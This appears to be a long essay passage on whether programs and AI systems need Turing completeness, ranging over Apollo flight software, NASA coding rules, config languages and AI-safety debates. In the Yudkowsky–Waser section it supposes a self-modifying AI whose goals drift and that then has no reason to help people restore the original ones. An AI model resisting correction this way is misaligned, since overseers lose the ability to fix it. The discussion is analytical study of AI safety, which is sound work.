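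"Silly" is a bit strong, since the Apollo filter could work out the error in a radar's angles during the flight, which some people would call learning. But Brooks is right about the main difference, because the filter's equations and list of unknowns were the same at the end of the flight as at the beginning.

His observation about learning doesn't settle whether the flight needed universality, because a program can be universal without learning anything, and a program that learns can have a fixed limit on its steps.

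### The Apollo 11 alarms

About five minutes into the descent, the lunar module's computer displayed alarm 1202, which meant that the Executive had run out of core sets.

The trouble came from the rendezvous radar, which the crew would need to find the command module after leaving the moon. They had switched it on early, as their checklist required. With its mode switch in the position they used, the radar's angle sensors ran on a different electrical supply from the circuits that read them. The two supplies had the same frequency but were out of step, so the signals didn't correspond to any angle, and the circuits sent the computer up to 6,400 pulses a second for each of two angles. Counting a pulse took 11.7 microseconds, so 12,800 pulses a second would use 15% of the computer's time. Grumman, which built the lunar module, later ran tests and put the greatest possible loss at 13.36%.

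The landing software had about 13% of its time to spare once the landing radar was working, and 10% or less when Buzz Aldrin called up an extra display of altitude data, code 1668. Aldrin connected the display with the alarms: "It appears to come up when we have a 1668 up." A 13% loss against a 10% margin leaves the computer about 0.06 seconds short in every two-second cycle. SERVICER had the lowest priority, so it was still running when its next copy was due to start. The unfinished copy kept its core set, the next one didn't finish either, and eventually no core sets were left.

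The Executive then restarted the software. About a year earlier, the programmers had been told to make the computer able to restart in the middle of a landing, so they had the programs record points from which each vital job could safely resume. A restart kept only the newest copy of SERVICER and dropped the stale copies and Aldrin's display, which brought the load back down. The next phase of the landing added calculations that let Armstrong choose a different landing site, and three more alarms followed within 40 seconds. The alarms stopped when he switched to a partly manual mode that needed less computing.

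A language in which every program stops would not have prevented this, because each copy of SERVICER would have finished with slightly more time. The programmers needed a proof that all the work due in each two-second period would fit within it. Bounded loops make such a proof much easier, because one can count the instructions. But the pulses took up computer time without any instruction in the program, so the count would have missed them. The document describing the electrical connection required the two supplies to have the same frequency but did not specify whether they should be in step. Engineers had found and recorded the fault while testing an earlier lunar module, but nobody corrected it.

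The designers had also prepared for endless loops. If the software seemed to be stuck in one, a hardware check triggered the same kind of restart as an overload did. After Apollo 11, the MIT programmers tried letting the two-second period lengthen when there was too much to do. In tests this version coped with very heavy losses of computing time, but it was never used on a flight.

Eyles describes two other faults in programs that stopped as they should. In January 1968, on an unmanned test of the lunar module, a routine waited a set time after ignition for the engine to build up thrust. Shortly before the flight, engineers had decided to open a fuel valve later than usual, which made the engine slower to start, but they hadn't told the programmers. The fixed limit was therefore too short, and the program shut the engine down when the time ran out.

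The other fault concerned the throttle on Apollo 11. The program allowed for a delay of 0.2 seconds between a throttle command and the engine's response. The official figure was 0.3 seconds, but the manufacturer had improved the engine, and the true delay was about 0.075 seconds. This mismatch made the throttle barely stable. An analysis by Eyles's colleague Allan Klumpp showed that if the program had used the official figure, the thrust would have swung between its minimum and maximum. Eyles believes the crew would then have had to give up the landing, although he invites someone with no personal stake to check this theory.

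### The Power of Ten rules

Rules for modern flight software deal with time and memory more directly. The best known are in *The Power of 10*, a short 2006 article by Gerard Holzmann. He worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which has built many of the agency's robotic spacecraft. Holzmann proposed only ten rules because he thought most coding guidelines had too many, often well over a hundred, and that some were hard to justify.

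One rule forbids recursion, as well as jumps that make a program's path hard to follow. Another requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit that a checking tool can prove without running the program. Loops meant to run forever, such as a scheduler's, are exempt, but Holzmann asks for a proof that they can't end. Two further rules forbid programs from requesting more memory after they have started and limit each function to one printed page. Perforce's *NASA Power of 10*, a data sheet for a checking tool, lists all ten rules as checkable without running the program, though the tool itself checked seven.

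Holzmann admits that the ban on recursion may be the biggest surprise. He bans it so that no chain of function calls can include the same function twice. A tool can then follow each chain to its end and add up the memory its calls use. If "control" needs 200 bytes and calls "filter", which needs 300 and calls "multiply", which needs 100, that chain can never use more than 600 bytes. The largest total for any chain is a proven limit for the whole program.

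Turner's total language, by contrast, allows recursion and has no loops. Both sets of rules ensure that programs stop, but Turner's don't limit memory use. Turner's compiler accepts a function that adds up a list by calling itself on the rest of the list. Run in the obvious way on a million items, that function needs space for a million unfinished calls, which a small flight computer may not have.

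The rules also don't require a new language. C is universal, and a C program that obeys all ten rules is still a C program, so engineers can keep their compilers and other tools. JPL cites the rules in its coding standard for mission-critical flight software in C.

### Orion and Artemis II

NASA's Orion capsule carried four astronauts around the moon on Artemis II in April 2026. *Orion GN&C MATLAB/Simulink Standards* (Henry, 2011) sets out rules for the capsule's guidance, navigation and control software that resemble Holzmann's. Engineers draw the algorithms as diagrams or write them in a small subset of MATLAB, and a tool turns them into C++. Functions written in this subset must have fewer than 60 lines and may call one another at most three levels deep. Engineers must set the size of every array before it is used, because programs written in the subset cannot request more memory while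 running.

The Orion rules at first only discouraged recursion, but banned it in April 2011. The stated reason is that the memory for function calls is limited and can overflow. The rules allow an exception if somebody proves that there is enough memory for the deepest possible recursion.

Deadlines were a practical difficulty here too. Jackson and Henry's *Orion GN&C Model Based Development* describes the software for the capsule's first test flight, which ran the control calculations 40 times a second. The team tested the diagrams so thoroughly beforehand that very few errors turned up in them later. Most of the later problems involved inefficient code.

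According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, Orion's main flight computers run more than 750,000 lines of code, which handle power, communications and life-critical systems as well as guidance. Apollo crews controlled power and cabin conditions mostly with switches and relays, according to 512 Pixels' *Building Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer*, so their computer did far less. Ragsdale, in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*, warns that engineers shouldn't make software more complex just because modern computers allow it.

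Orion has four flight computer modules, each with a pair of processors that check each other. If the two disagree, the module stops all output, resets, gets the current state from the other modules and rejoins them, all within 22 seconds. TechRadar's *'We can lose three [computers] and still ride through'* reports that the system also isolates and resets any module that does not finish its work on time. A late answer therefore counts as a fault, even if it is correct. Apollo's lander had only one main computer, with a much weaker backup, so it had to recover from its overload by dropping work.

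However, four copies of the same program can all be late for the same reason. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026) describes a separate backup computer on Orion, with a different operating system and simpler software that another team wrote independently. A proof that every loop ends would not replace this backup, which is there for mistakes that nobody foresaw.

### What the example leaves out

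The flight's calculations can be written in a restricted language, but the Apollo computer was a general-purpose machine. With unlimited memory, it could have run any program. Its makers gave it an interpreter, a program that ran code written in a second language that supported vectors and matrices. The interpreted code ran ten times slower, according to American Scientist, but took up much less of the scarce memory.

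This generality was useful in emergencies. On Apollo 14 a faulty switch was sending a false abort signal, which could have ruined the landing. While the spacecraft was in lunar orbit, Eyles worked out how to make the program ignore the switch by changing a few values in memory, and the astronauts typed in the changes with 61 keystrokes. For Apollo 17 he tested small programs that the crew could load into spare erasable memory if certain equipment failed. These repairs required a machine that could run instructions its makers had not put into the fixed memory, but none required an unbounded loop, and one can build such a machine with a limit on the steps it takes.

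Part of designing the mission, as distinct from flying it, is a bounded search. In the late 1950s Laning simulated the solar system on an IBM 650 to find round trips to Mars, and in January 1961 Battin discovered a route from the Earth past Venus and Mars and back that in theory needs no further propulsion. Suppose we look for the best flight to the moon in a two-year period by trying a launch in each of the 17,520 hours, with 25 flight times from 48 to 72 hours. That makes 438,000 coasts and at most about 11 billion passes through the loop above. At 200 instructions a pass, a laptop that executes 10 billion instructions a second would need about four minutes. On the Apollo computer, with 100 multiplications a pass as before, the multiplications alone would have taken more than 30 years.

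Inventing the recursive filter by search would have been harder than choosing a launch date, because inventions have no ready list of candidates. A program could in principle go through every design that fits on a certain number of pages and simulate each for a limited number of steps. LOOP can express this search because it is bounded, but the search would take impractically long, and nobody knows how many pages would be enough. An unbounded search would try longer and longer designs until one worked, and would run forever if none did.

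Design work therefore needs an unbounded search only if it must find a solution whenever one exists, however long that takes. Real projects have deadlines, which limit the number of steps a search can take. In May 1961, for example, President Kennedy asked for a moon landing before the end of the decade. But if a limited search finds nothing, the engineers can't tell whether no solution exists or whether they stopped too soon.

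Mission design is also hard to describe as a search because the goal keeps changing. A 2026 NASA paper describes Artemis as a collection of government, commercial and foreign systems that mature at different times while policy changes. It warns that people can come to treat provisional assumptions as facts. A search program needs a test for recognising a good design, and on a project like this people have to keep revising the test.

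## The case that a general or learning system must be universal

Engineers could write the Apollo programs with bounded loops because they knew before launch what each program had to compute. The makers of a learning system don't know this, since they build it partly to find procedures nobody has thought of. Some people conclude that such a system must be universal, and a few conclude that nobody can prove it safe.

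### Waser's argument against provable AI

The AI researcher Mark Waser put the second conclusion to Eliezer Yudkowsky in an online discussion, before deep learning came to dominate AI research in the 2010s. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to build what he called Friendly AI. It would rewrite its own program, become far more capable than people, and provably keep the goals it started with. Waser's objection can be set out as two premises and a conclusion:

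- A system that can learn without limit must be Turing complete.
- Rice's theorem rules out proofs about what a Turing-complete system will do.
- Therefore a system can have unlimited learning or proven behaviour, but not both.

Yudkowsky rejected the premise about proof, because Rice's theorem doesn't stop a designer from choosing one program and proving things about it. He pointed out that processor engineers design circuits that multiply, and prove that they do. The engineers use only designs they can analyse, which means rejecting some that would have worked.

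The example is a little too easy, because a multiplying circuit isn't universal. One that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so in principle one could try them all. But people can also prove things about universal systems, so Waser's premise about proof is false. For example, a program could run any program it is given, replace each output number above 100 with 100, and send the result to a heater as a power setting. The whole system is universal, because zeros and ones pass through unchanged and are enough to encode any result. It is still easy to prove that the heater never gets a setting above 100, whatever the inner program does.

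Yudkowsky's reply leaves an important part of Waser's objection unanswered. The heater proof works because the limit holds whatever the inner program learns. Whether an AI keeps to its makers' goals depends on what it comes to believe and what plans it makes, and nobody can check a plan for harm by comparing it with a fixed limit such as 100. The reply establishes that some programs have proofs, but not that any of those programs is a powerful general learner. Waser could therefore reasonably demand that Yudkowsky show his proposed design to be one of the provable cases. Yudkowsky couldn't do so because he had no finished design, though Waser hadn't shown that such a design was impossible.

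### How small errors accumulate

Yudkowsky wanted a proof because a system may improve itself thousands of times, and a small chance of error at each change can add up to near-certain failure. If each modification independently has a chance p of damaging the system's goals, the probability that the goals survive n modifications is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of damage per modification | Goals intact after 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
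|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Testing can hardly establish an error rate as low as one in a million. For 95% confidence, the system would have to make about three million modifications in a row without a failure, and these would have to resemble the modifications that a more capable version of the system will make later.

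With proofs, the risk no longer grows with the number of modifications. Suppose the system adopts a modification only if a checker accepts a proof that the modification preserves the system's goals, and suppose there is a 2% chance of a mistake in the checker or in the statement of the goals. If there is no mistake, every accepted modification is safe. So, leaving aside hardware faults, the chance that all of them are safe is at least 98%, whether there are ten or ten thousand.

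The calculation without proofs depends on a constant error rate. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 and halved with each new version of the system, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 500. People could also find and undo bad modifications. If they caught 99 out of every 100, the chance of surviving 1,000 modifications at the 1-in-1,000 rate would rise from 37% to 99%. But a system whose goals have changed will judge later modifications by its new goals, and it may have no reason to help anyone restore the old ones.

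So a self-modifying system needs either a tiny error rate, which proof is one way to achieve, or a reliable way to reverse errors. The same arithmetic applies to a system that rewrites itself in a restricted language, so this need doesn't depend on universality.

### Does a learner have to be able to model anything?

Waser's other premise, that unlimited learning requires Turing completeness, still has defenders. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) compares general intelligence with Turing completeness. A set of rules for manipulating data is either universal or not, and Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is all-or-nothing in the same way.

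Ruthenis starts from the fact that any agent is part of a world too large to fit in its mind, so it relies on simplified descriptions. People predict a ball's path without tracking its particles, and think of a mass of traders as a market. But the rules for balls are nothing like the rules for particles or markets, and an agent can't know what kind of rules it will meet next. Ruthenis concludes that it must be able to model any mathematical object. He thinks people can do this, and that the limits on their memory are only a matter of degree, which pen and paper can partly overcome.

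Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar claim in December 2025, in a public argument with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun had said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system's architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He called both human brains and AI foundation models, which are large models adapted to many uses, "approximate Turing Machines".

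Hassabis's claim is stronger than universality, which only means that a machine can run any program somebody gives it. A learner has to find the program from experience, and there are formal limits on what any learner can find that way. Universality also requires very little. The rules of *Magic: The Gathering* have it, so universality alone can't explain human intelligence.

The weak point in Ruthenis's argument is the inference that a learner needs every procedure because we don't know which ones it will need. Someone who writes an addition routine doesn't know which numbers people will type in, but the routine handles them all. Similarly, the makers of a learning system can choose a language that includes every procedure the system could ever use, without knowing which ones it will discover. By the step-bound theorem, even LOOP is enough for this. The same proof gives a LOOP program that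 takes the text of any Turing machine as data and runs it for a given number of steps. A learner written in LOOP could therefore try procedures that nobody had written down when it was built, as long as it limited the number of steps in each trial.

A learner with a fixed limit on each trial could not carry on indefinitely. If an outer loop keeps raising the limit for as long as the system runs, as when McBride's user keeps adding fuel, the whole system is universal again, even though each trial stops. Whether the learner itself must be universal then depends on whether the outer loop counts as part of it. The premise that a learner must be universal is true if it has endless time and memory, but nobody in this debate has shown that it is true of a learner that has to produce something useful by a certain date.

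### Shapira's argument from programmable chips

People may build general systems even where no task requires them. Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who favours a pause in AI development, argues in the essay *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (December 2023) that this happened with electronics and will happen with AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can.

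He calls an AI "goal-complete" if it accepts any goal as input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future towards that goal. Such an AI could pursue any other AI's goal, just as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's computation.

In the early 1970s each video game had its own logic circuits, and so did *Breakout*, a 1976 game about knocking out bricks with a ball. Manufacturers later adopted chips that can run any program and installed a different program for each product, so *Breakout*'s circuit board would have been a poor guide to how later games worked. They used these chips even for games like *Pac-Man*, whose rules, as far as Shapira knows, aren't Turing complete. Microwave oven manufacturers made the same change, and he observes that an electric toothbrush now has an architecture similar to that of the Apollo guidance computer.

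Shapira thinks this was predictable because games, word processors and oven timers all process information, and a universal chip is a general information processor. He sees most other tools as clumsy ways of steering the future towards outcomes people want, so a general steering device should replace them, with a goal in place of the installed program. He regarded GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, as the largest step so far in that direction because it gave satisfying answers to such a wide range of requests. He also cites natural selection, which produced human brains that can pursue goals their ancestors never had.

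His history mainly supports an economic claim, that manufacturers will choose a general machine when one design can be cheap and serve many purposes. It is a poor argument that useful tasks need universality, since an oven timer plainly doesn't need it. Using a general chip also doesn't rule out proof, because a microwave's makers install one fixed program and can prove things about that program. The makers of a goal-complete AI would lose this advantage, because they would supply the goal and the AI would work out the procedure. A proof would then have to cover whatever procedures the AI might choose.

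### Goals, reliability and specialised parts

One commenter on Shapira's essay objected that goal-completeness, unlike Turing completeness, has no exact meaning. The objection rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Suppose a goal is any choice of which of four closed boxes count as good. There are 16 such goals, and each box is good under eight of them. If you open the first box and it is good, eight goals remain possible, and the second box is good under four of those. Whatever you have seen so far, the next box has an even chance of being good, so no method of choosing boxes is better than picking at random. The commenter argued that if "any goal" includes every possible arrangement of the atoms in the universe, a superintelligence does no better on average than random action.

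Shapira called this pedantic. Most possible Turing machines produce enormous, nearly random outputs that no real computer could print either, yet people still find Turing completeness a useful idea. He meant that many people can make plans that do much better than chance for a very broad range of goals, and that other animals and narrow AI systems can't.

The commenter pointed out that a machine trying random actions forever would eventually reach any goal it could reach at all, so the definition depends mostly on the word "effectively". Shapira agreed that a very slow or weak system is a degenerate case. Goal-completeness differs from Turing completeness in this respect, because success at steering comes in degrees, while a universal machine reproduces another machine's answer exactly, however slowly. No theorem marks the point at which an AI becomes goal-complete, so none establishes that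 anything follows from reaching it.

A computer engineer in the same discussion objected on grounds of reliability. The engineer argued that programmable chips took over because logic gates are cheap and almost never fail, so a chip can perform more steps than the job needs without harm. AI systems fail much more often. Engineers don't completely trust even chips. The engineer described a water heater whose designer added a thermal fuse in case the microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, left the heating element on.

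Shapira replied that a microcontroller gets its reliability from the same electronic components as a special-purpose circuit, and that the designer would probably have wanted the fuse with either one. Software can even be more reliable, because writing it correctly is often easier than designing a complicated circuit, and because it can monitor and correct itself. He saw no reason to expect a goal-complete AI to contain an unusually unreliable component.

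The engineer answered that the trouble comes from how such a system works. The engineer said that a typical self-driving system evaluates the road frame by frame and keeps only a few specified facts from one frame to the next, such as the speed of nearby vehicles. A system that carries its own thoughts forward has a vast internal state, so if it crashes a bus, nobody can work out why. Shapira expected people to use it anyway, because it would drive better than both people and narrower systems.

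This looks like the stronger part of the engineer's case. A better average record would be a reason to use the general system, but it wouldn't help anyone prove that a particular kind of crash can't happen. The frame-by-frame design makes such a proof easier by limiting what the proof has to cover.

They also disagreed about specialised parts. The engineer had worked on products that could have used a Raspberry Pi, a $5 computer that runs Linux, but used a microcontroller wherever possible because it was simpler, more reliable and $3 cheaper. The engineer expected AI to be treated the same way, with engineers training a small model to copy a general one at a single task, restricting its inputs and preventing it from learning further. Shapira agreed that this would sometimes happen, as with chips that only mine Bitcoin. He expected goal-complete AIs to design such specialised hardware themselves.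 The engineer replied that the reason to specialise was competent engineering more than cost, since any system with the authority to steer a bus or approve expenses needs safeguards.

A microcontroller is as universal as a Raspberry Pi, apart from its limited memory. The engineer's example is therefore a reason to keep the deployed system simple, but not a reason to use a language in which some functions can't be written.

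### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that AI can become superhuman at nearly every task without anyone building a general agent. He calls this system of specialised services "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs one kind of task, such as translating text or designing a component, and one of them develops new services.

This last service makes the collection general. If people need something that no existing service can do, they use the development service to make one that can. Drexler therefore treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, and separates learning from competence. For example, a company can collect the experience of a whole fleet of self-driving cars, train a system centrally and send the result to every car, so no car has to learn for itself. Services don't have to modify themselves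 either, because the development process can replace them.

Translation is one of his main examples. A translation system may need broad knowledge of the world, because the right word often depends on what the text is about. But its task is still narrow, since it only receives a text and returns a translation. Its developers can also limit its time, memory and access to other systems.

A service that accepts at most 10,000 words and must reply within a minute doesn't need universality in the mathematical sense, because every run has a fixed limit. Waser's choice between learning and proof also seems less strict, because the open-ended learning happens during development and people can examine each service before they use it. They still have to do that examination, and a trained network can be very hard to understand even if it has a time limit. Drexler expects that deep-learning methods may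 remain opaque.

A system made of bounded services is not necessarily bounded. Simple parts can form a universal system, as the cells in Conway's Game of Life do. A service that does a fixed amount of work per call can also become part of a universal system if another program keeps calling it and stores its results. Limiting the whole system therefore requires limiting how its services call one another.

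Combining services compounds errors too. If a job passes through 50 services that each independently handle it correctly 99.9% of the time, it succeeds about 95% of the time. But developers can put checks between services, which is harder to do inside a single opaque system.

Drexler writes that services could empower people with bad intentions and make dangerous general agents easier to build, and that they reduce the problem of controlling such agents but don't solve it. He disagrees with Shapira mainly about incentives. Drexler thinks general agents offer no compelling value once services can do the same work, whereas Shapira expects the general system to outperform the narrow ones.

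### Specialists and the process that makes them

LeCun and three colleagues have since argued for specialists again in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply to Hassabis that it isn't obvious that brains are even approximately Turing complete. Even if brains are, they argue, it matters little, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, for example, but ordinary computers play far better. They conclude that since people are useful despite these limits, an AI doesn't have to be general to be useful.

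Hassabis replied that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is good evidence that people can learn a very broad range of things, but such breadth doesn't require the ability to learn everything computable.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This argument applies to a system that must already be good at everything, but not to Hassabis's claim about what an architecture could learn. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory without spending energy on the ones it isn't running.

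Their better evidence is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on one scientific problem. They also mention models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, but this example supports both sides, since the specialised subsets are parts of a single system that accepts every kind of query. They concede, with regret, that one type of language model now dominates the most advanced "general" AI, partly because researchers share tools and benchmarks. This is similar to what one would expect from Shapira's history of the programmable chip.

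They propose that the field aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They want separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry, but by their definition, whatever produces those specialists has to be able to learn both jobs.

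## The view that the distinction changes little in practice

Turner thought programmers would gain a lot by giving up universality, and Ruthenis thinks a general intelligence needs it. If the programmer Alex Kladov, who writes as matklad, is right, hardly anyone would notice whether a language or system was universal.

The step-bound theorem implies that a restricted language can express any algorithm fast enough to be useful, so the restriction rules out very little that people want. It also offers little protection, because it still allows programs that take a billion years, which are as useless as endless ones. matklad adds that anyone who has to guard against endless programs must also guard against very slow ones. A time limit that catches the slow programs will also catch the endless ones, so banning endless loops adds no further protection.

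### How quickly a program that stops becomes useless

Nested loops show how little it takes:

```
repeat 1,000 times:
    repeat 1,000 times:
        repeat 1,000 times:
            do one small piece of work
```

These three loops run a billion steps, which takes a tenth of a second on a computer that does ten billion steps a second. Each further loop makes the program a thousand times slower. Four loops take 100 seconds, five take 28 hours, six take about three years, and ten take about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe. Even the ten-loop version meets Holzmann's rule for flight software, because every loop has a fixed limit that a tool can check.

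At least the running time of this program is easy to predict, by multiplying the limits. LOOP also lets a program calculate its own limits:

```
x := 1
repeat 5 times:
    y := 1
    repeat x times:
        y := y + y
    x := y
```

Each pass of the outer loop replaces x with 2^x. The values are 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. That takes 65,559 doublings, which a laptop finishes almost at once. If we change the 5 to a 6, the last inner loop has 2^65,536 passes, and no computer will ever finish it. Both versions are valid LOOP programs and provably stop.

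Taking away numbered loops doesn't help much. If a language's only loop is "for each item in this list", a program can still double a list's length by joining the list to itself. Thirty such lines turn a single item into a list of more than a billion, which the program can then loop over.

Some designers of total languages accept all this. Dhall is a total language for configuration files, which hold the settings of other software. *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020), by the language's author, concedes that the lack of universality provides few safety guarantees by itself, and gives an implementation of the Ackermann function in Dhall. Dhall can express that function because, like System T, it has higher-order functions.

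### What people want from a configuration language

Programmers argue about this most when discussing configuration. A large system may have thousands of nearly identical settings, so engineers want variables and functions to avoid repeating themselves, and soon they want a small programming language. Many designers insist that this language must not be Turing-complete, a phrase matklad thinks they use as "a sort of rallying cry" for other properties that have no catchy name. Dhall's author similarly says that one reason to advertise totality is that it implies the language got several other things right, and another is that the phrase appeals to Dhall's intended users.

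matklad's list of what they really want begins with determinism, meaning the same result on every run. Python isn't deterministic in this sense, because the expression "id([])" creates an empty list and returns a number identifying it, which can differ each time. That is a nuisance in configuration, because many systems save earlier results and reuse them for as long as the configuration stays the same. The language should also be defined precisely enough that two separate implementations always agree. It should be pure, so that a file's meaning doesn't depend on other files or on the settings of the machine that reads it. And it should run in a sandbox, with no access to passwords or anything else an attacker might want.

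Totality guarantees none of these four properties. A total language could include an operation like Python's "id", and every program would still stop. A total program could also read a password, send it to a stranger and then stop. Nor do the four properties guarantee totality. A Turing machine may run forever, but it has all four because it always does the same thing with the same tape, has an exact definition, and can't read or change anything except the tape.

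Running time is harder to limit. matklad thinks only two approaches work. One is metering, and the other is to make processing time obviously proportional to the size of the input, as when a program reads a template once and fills in each blank with a short value. A program that compares every item in a list with every other item doesn't qualify, because a list ten times as long takes it a hundred times as long.

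### Metering instead of restriction

A metered interpreter counts down a program's steps from a fixed limit, as with McBride's fuel, and stops the program with an error if the count reaches zero. Programmers can keep their universal language and don't have to prove anything about their loops. With an ordinary time limit, a slow computer may run out of time on a file that a fast one can handle, but the number of steps is the same on both, so metering keeps the language deterministic. Some blockchains meter the programs that their users submit.

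However, each step has to do very little work. If joining two pieces of text counts as one step however long they are, a program can start with a single character, join the text to itself 40 times and end up with about a terabyte. The meter therefore has to count more steps for longer text, or memory needs a separate limit.

Metering is itself a restriction, since a universal language with a fixed limit on steps can no longer compute everything. It differs from restricting the language in when people find out that a program is too slow. This hardly matters for a configuration file, because an engineer sees an error message and fixes the file before anything starts. On a spacecraft, stopping a guidance calculation halfway may be as bad as finishing it late. The engineers have to know before launch that the calculation will finish within the limit, which they can't learn from metering alone.

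The designers of Jsonnet, another configuration language, chose to make it universal. Jsonnet's *Language Design* explains that enforcing termination would either make some programs hard or impossible to write, or require programmers to supply evidence that their programs stop. Even a program guaranteed to stop could use any amount of memory or processor time on a large input. The designers concluded that enforcing termination would create more problems than it solved.

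### Restricted languages that gained recursion

An engineer who worked on three restricted languages in industry saw the same thing happen with each. The designers banned recursion and unbounded loops and announced that every program would stop, which people without technical training took to mean that it would stop soon. Programmers then found that simple tasks required ingenuity. The designers eventually added recursion, which made the programs simpler.

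Quicksort is a good example of the puzzles. Without recursion, a programmer can keep a list of the parts still to be sorted and work through it in a loop. The loop needs a limit, and about n² steps are always enough to sort n items. But two of the three languages had no efficient way to count to n², so the program had to build a list of that length and loop over it. For a million items, that list has a trillion entries, whereas ordinary quicksort usually makes about 30 million comparisons.

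One of the three languages was DAML, which the company Digital Asset designed for business agreements. In 2016 the company described DAML as intentionally not Turing complete, because a universal language would be harder to analyse. By 2020 its manual covered recursion. A colleague later explained that the ban on recursion had never really been meant to guarantee that programs stop. DAML originally came with a tool that checked, before a program ran, that it could never attempt anything its user had no authority to do, and the designers wanted to keep programs simple enough for this tool. But the tool ignored most of the data and checked only which statements a program could reach. Recursion doesn't let a program reach any new statements, so the tool could have handled it all along.

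Configuration languages tend to become Turing complete eventually because people want to compute things with the settings, according to a paper quoted in *Config DSLs* on Borg, Omega and Kubernetes, Google's systems for managing large groups of computers.

The engineer allowed two exceptions. One is languages for writing proofs, such as Idris, whose compilers can recognise many kinds of recursion that stop. The other is languages such as Hume, which restrict programs enough for a tool to work out in advance how much time and memory a program needs. These exceptions cover most of what Turner and Holzmann wanted, and Turner restricted recursion but never proposed to ban it, so the three failures are poor evidence against either of them.

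Some languages have also moved in the other direction. The template system of C++, which runs while a program is being compiled, proved to be universal, so a compiler could in principle run for ever. Many people came to regard this as a mistake, and later languages with similar features included checks to ensure that such computations stop. In the discussion of the engineer's account, somebody predicted that Dhall would add recursion too. It apparently hadn't by April 2026, when a user complained in *Config languages (and Dhall)* that the ban on recursion really limits the language. One could presumably still write a Dhall program that would take too long to finish in practice.

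### Universality by accident

Designers can also build a universal system by accident. Gwern Branwen's catalogue *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* collects examples and argues that it is difficult to build a useful system that isn't universal. A system needs little more than a way to choose between two actions depending on stored data, room to store more data, and something to keep the process going.

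The catalogue leaves out systems designed to be programmable, along with most games, because many games include a scripting language. It makes an exception for *Age of Empires II*, in which villagers chasing goats can imitate a logic gate. PowerPoint's animations can imitate a Turing machine if a person keeps clicking the only clickable item. CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, can run Rule 110, a universal system in which each cell in a row switches on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. This also used to require mouse clicks, but apparently they have not been needed in the Chrome browser since February 2026.

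Some of these results are weaker than they sound. A 50-byte JPEG XL image file can run Rule 110, but the format seems to divide images into squares at most 1,024 pixels wide, which severely limits the computation.

### A universal machine that only copies data

One example is "mov", an instruction in the x86 processors that most PCs use. It copies a value from one place to another, but can't add, compare, or jump to another part of the program. In *mov is Turing-complete* (2013), Stephen Dolan shows how to imitate any Turing machine using only mov instructions and a single jump at the end that sends the program back to the start.

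The main difficulty is comparing two symbols. Dolan represents each symbol by a memory address, for example 400 for the symbol 0 and 500 for the symbol 1. To compare the symbol on the tape with one in the machine's table, the program writes the value 0 at the tape symbol's address, writes the value 1 at the table symbol's address, and reads the tape symbol's address again. It reads 1 if the symbols match, because the second value replaced the first, and 0 if they differ, because the values went to different addresses.

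Next, the program has to act on the result of the comparison, but it cannot jump. Instead, it stores the value to use for a mismatch at one memory address and the value to use for a match at the next. It then reads from the first address plus the result, which selects between the two values as an "if" would.

The tape is cut at the scanned square, much as in the proof of the step-bound theorem, except that each half is a chain of squares in which every square contains the address of the next. To move right, the program adds the current square to the left chain and takes the nearest square from the right one. The machine's table is also a set of chains, one for each state, listing that state's rules. In each pass the program tries one rule:

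- It compares the rule's symbol with the symbol on the tape.
- It writes a symbol on the tape, choosing the rule's new symbol if there was a match and the old one if there wasn't.
- It moves along the tape in the rule's direction. If there was no match, it takes back the square it has just put down, so nothing changes.
- It chooses the rule to try next, which is the first rule of the new state after a match and the next rule of the same state otherwise.

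If no rules are left, the program reads from address 0. Programs aren't allowed to read that address, so it crashes, which serves as halting. Otherwise the jump starts another pass.

Without Dolan's jump, the program would be a fixed list of copying instructions and would always finish. Its universality comes entirely from repeating that list without limit. McBride's total programs also depend on unlimited repetition for their universality, and in the PowerPoint example the person clicking through the slides provides it.

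A later project compiled the game *Doom* into "mov" instructions. It draws about one frame every seven hours.

### What accidental universality means for security

Branwen thinks such discoveries matter for security because an attacker who can run a program inside another system can work out what to do next instead of attacking blindly. For example, attackers who wanted to spy on dissidents built a small computer out of the operations of JBIG2, an image compression format, and used it to break into the dissidents' devices.

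But the attack also relied on a memory error in the software that read the images. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher, objects in a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, that you can't tell from universality whether an attack is possible. He argues that this depends on which states the attacker can get the system into. A universal program that can only turn text into other text can perform any computation, but it can't open a file or connect to the internet unless somebody has given it a way to.

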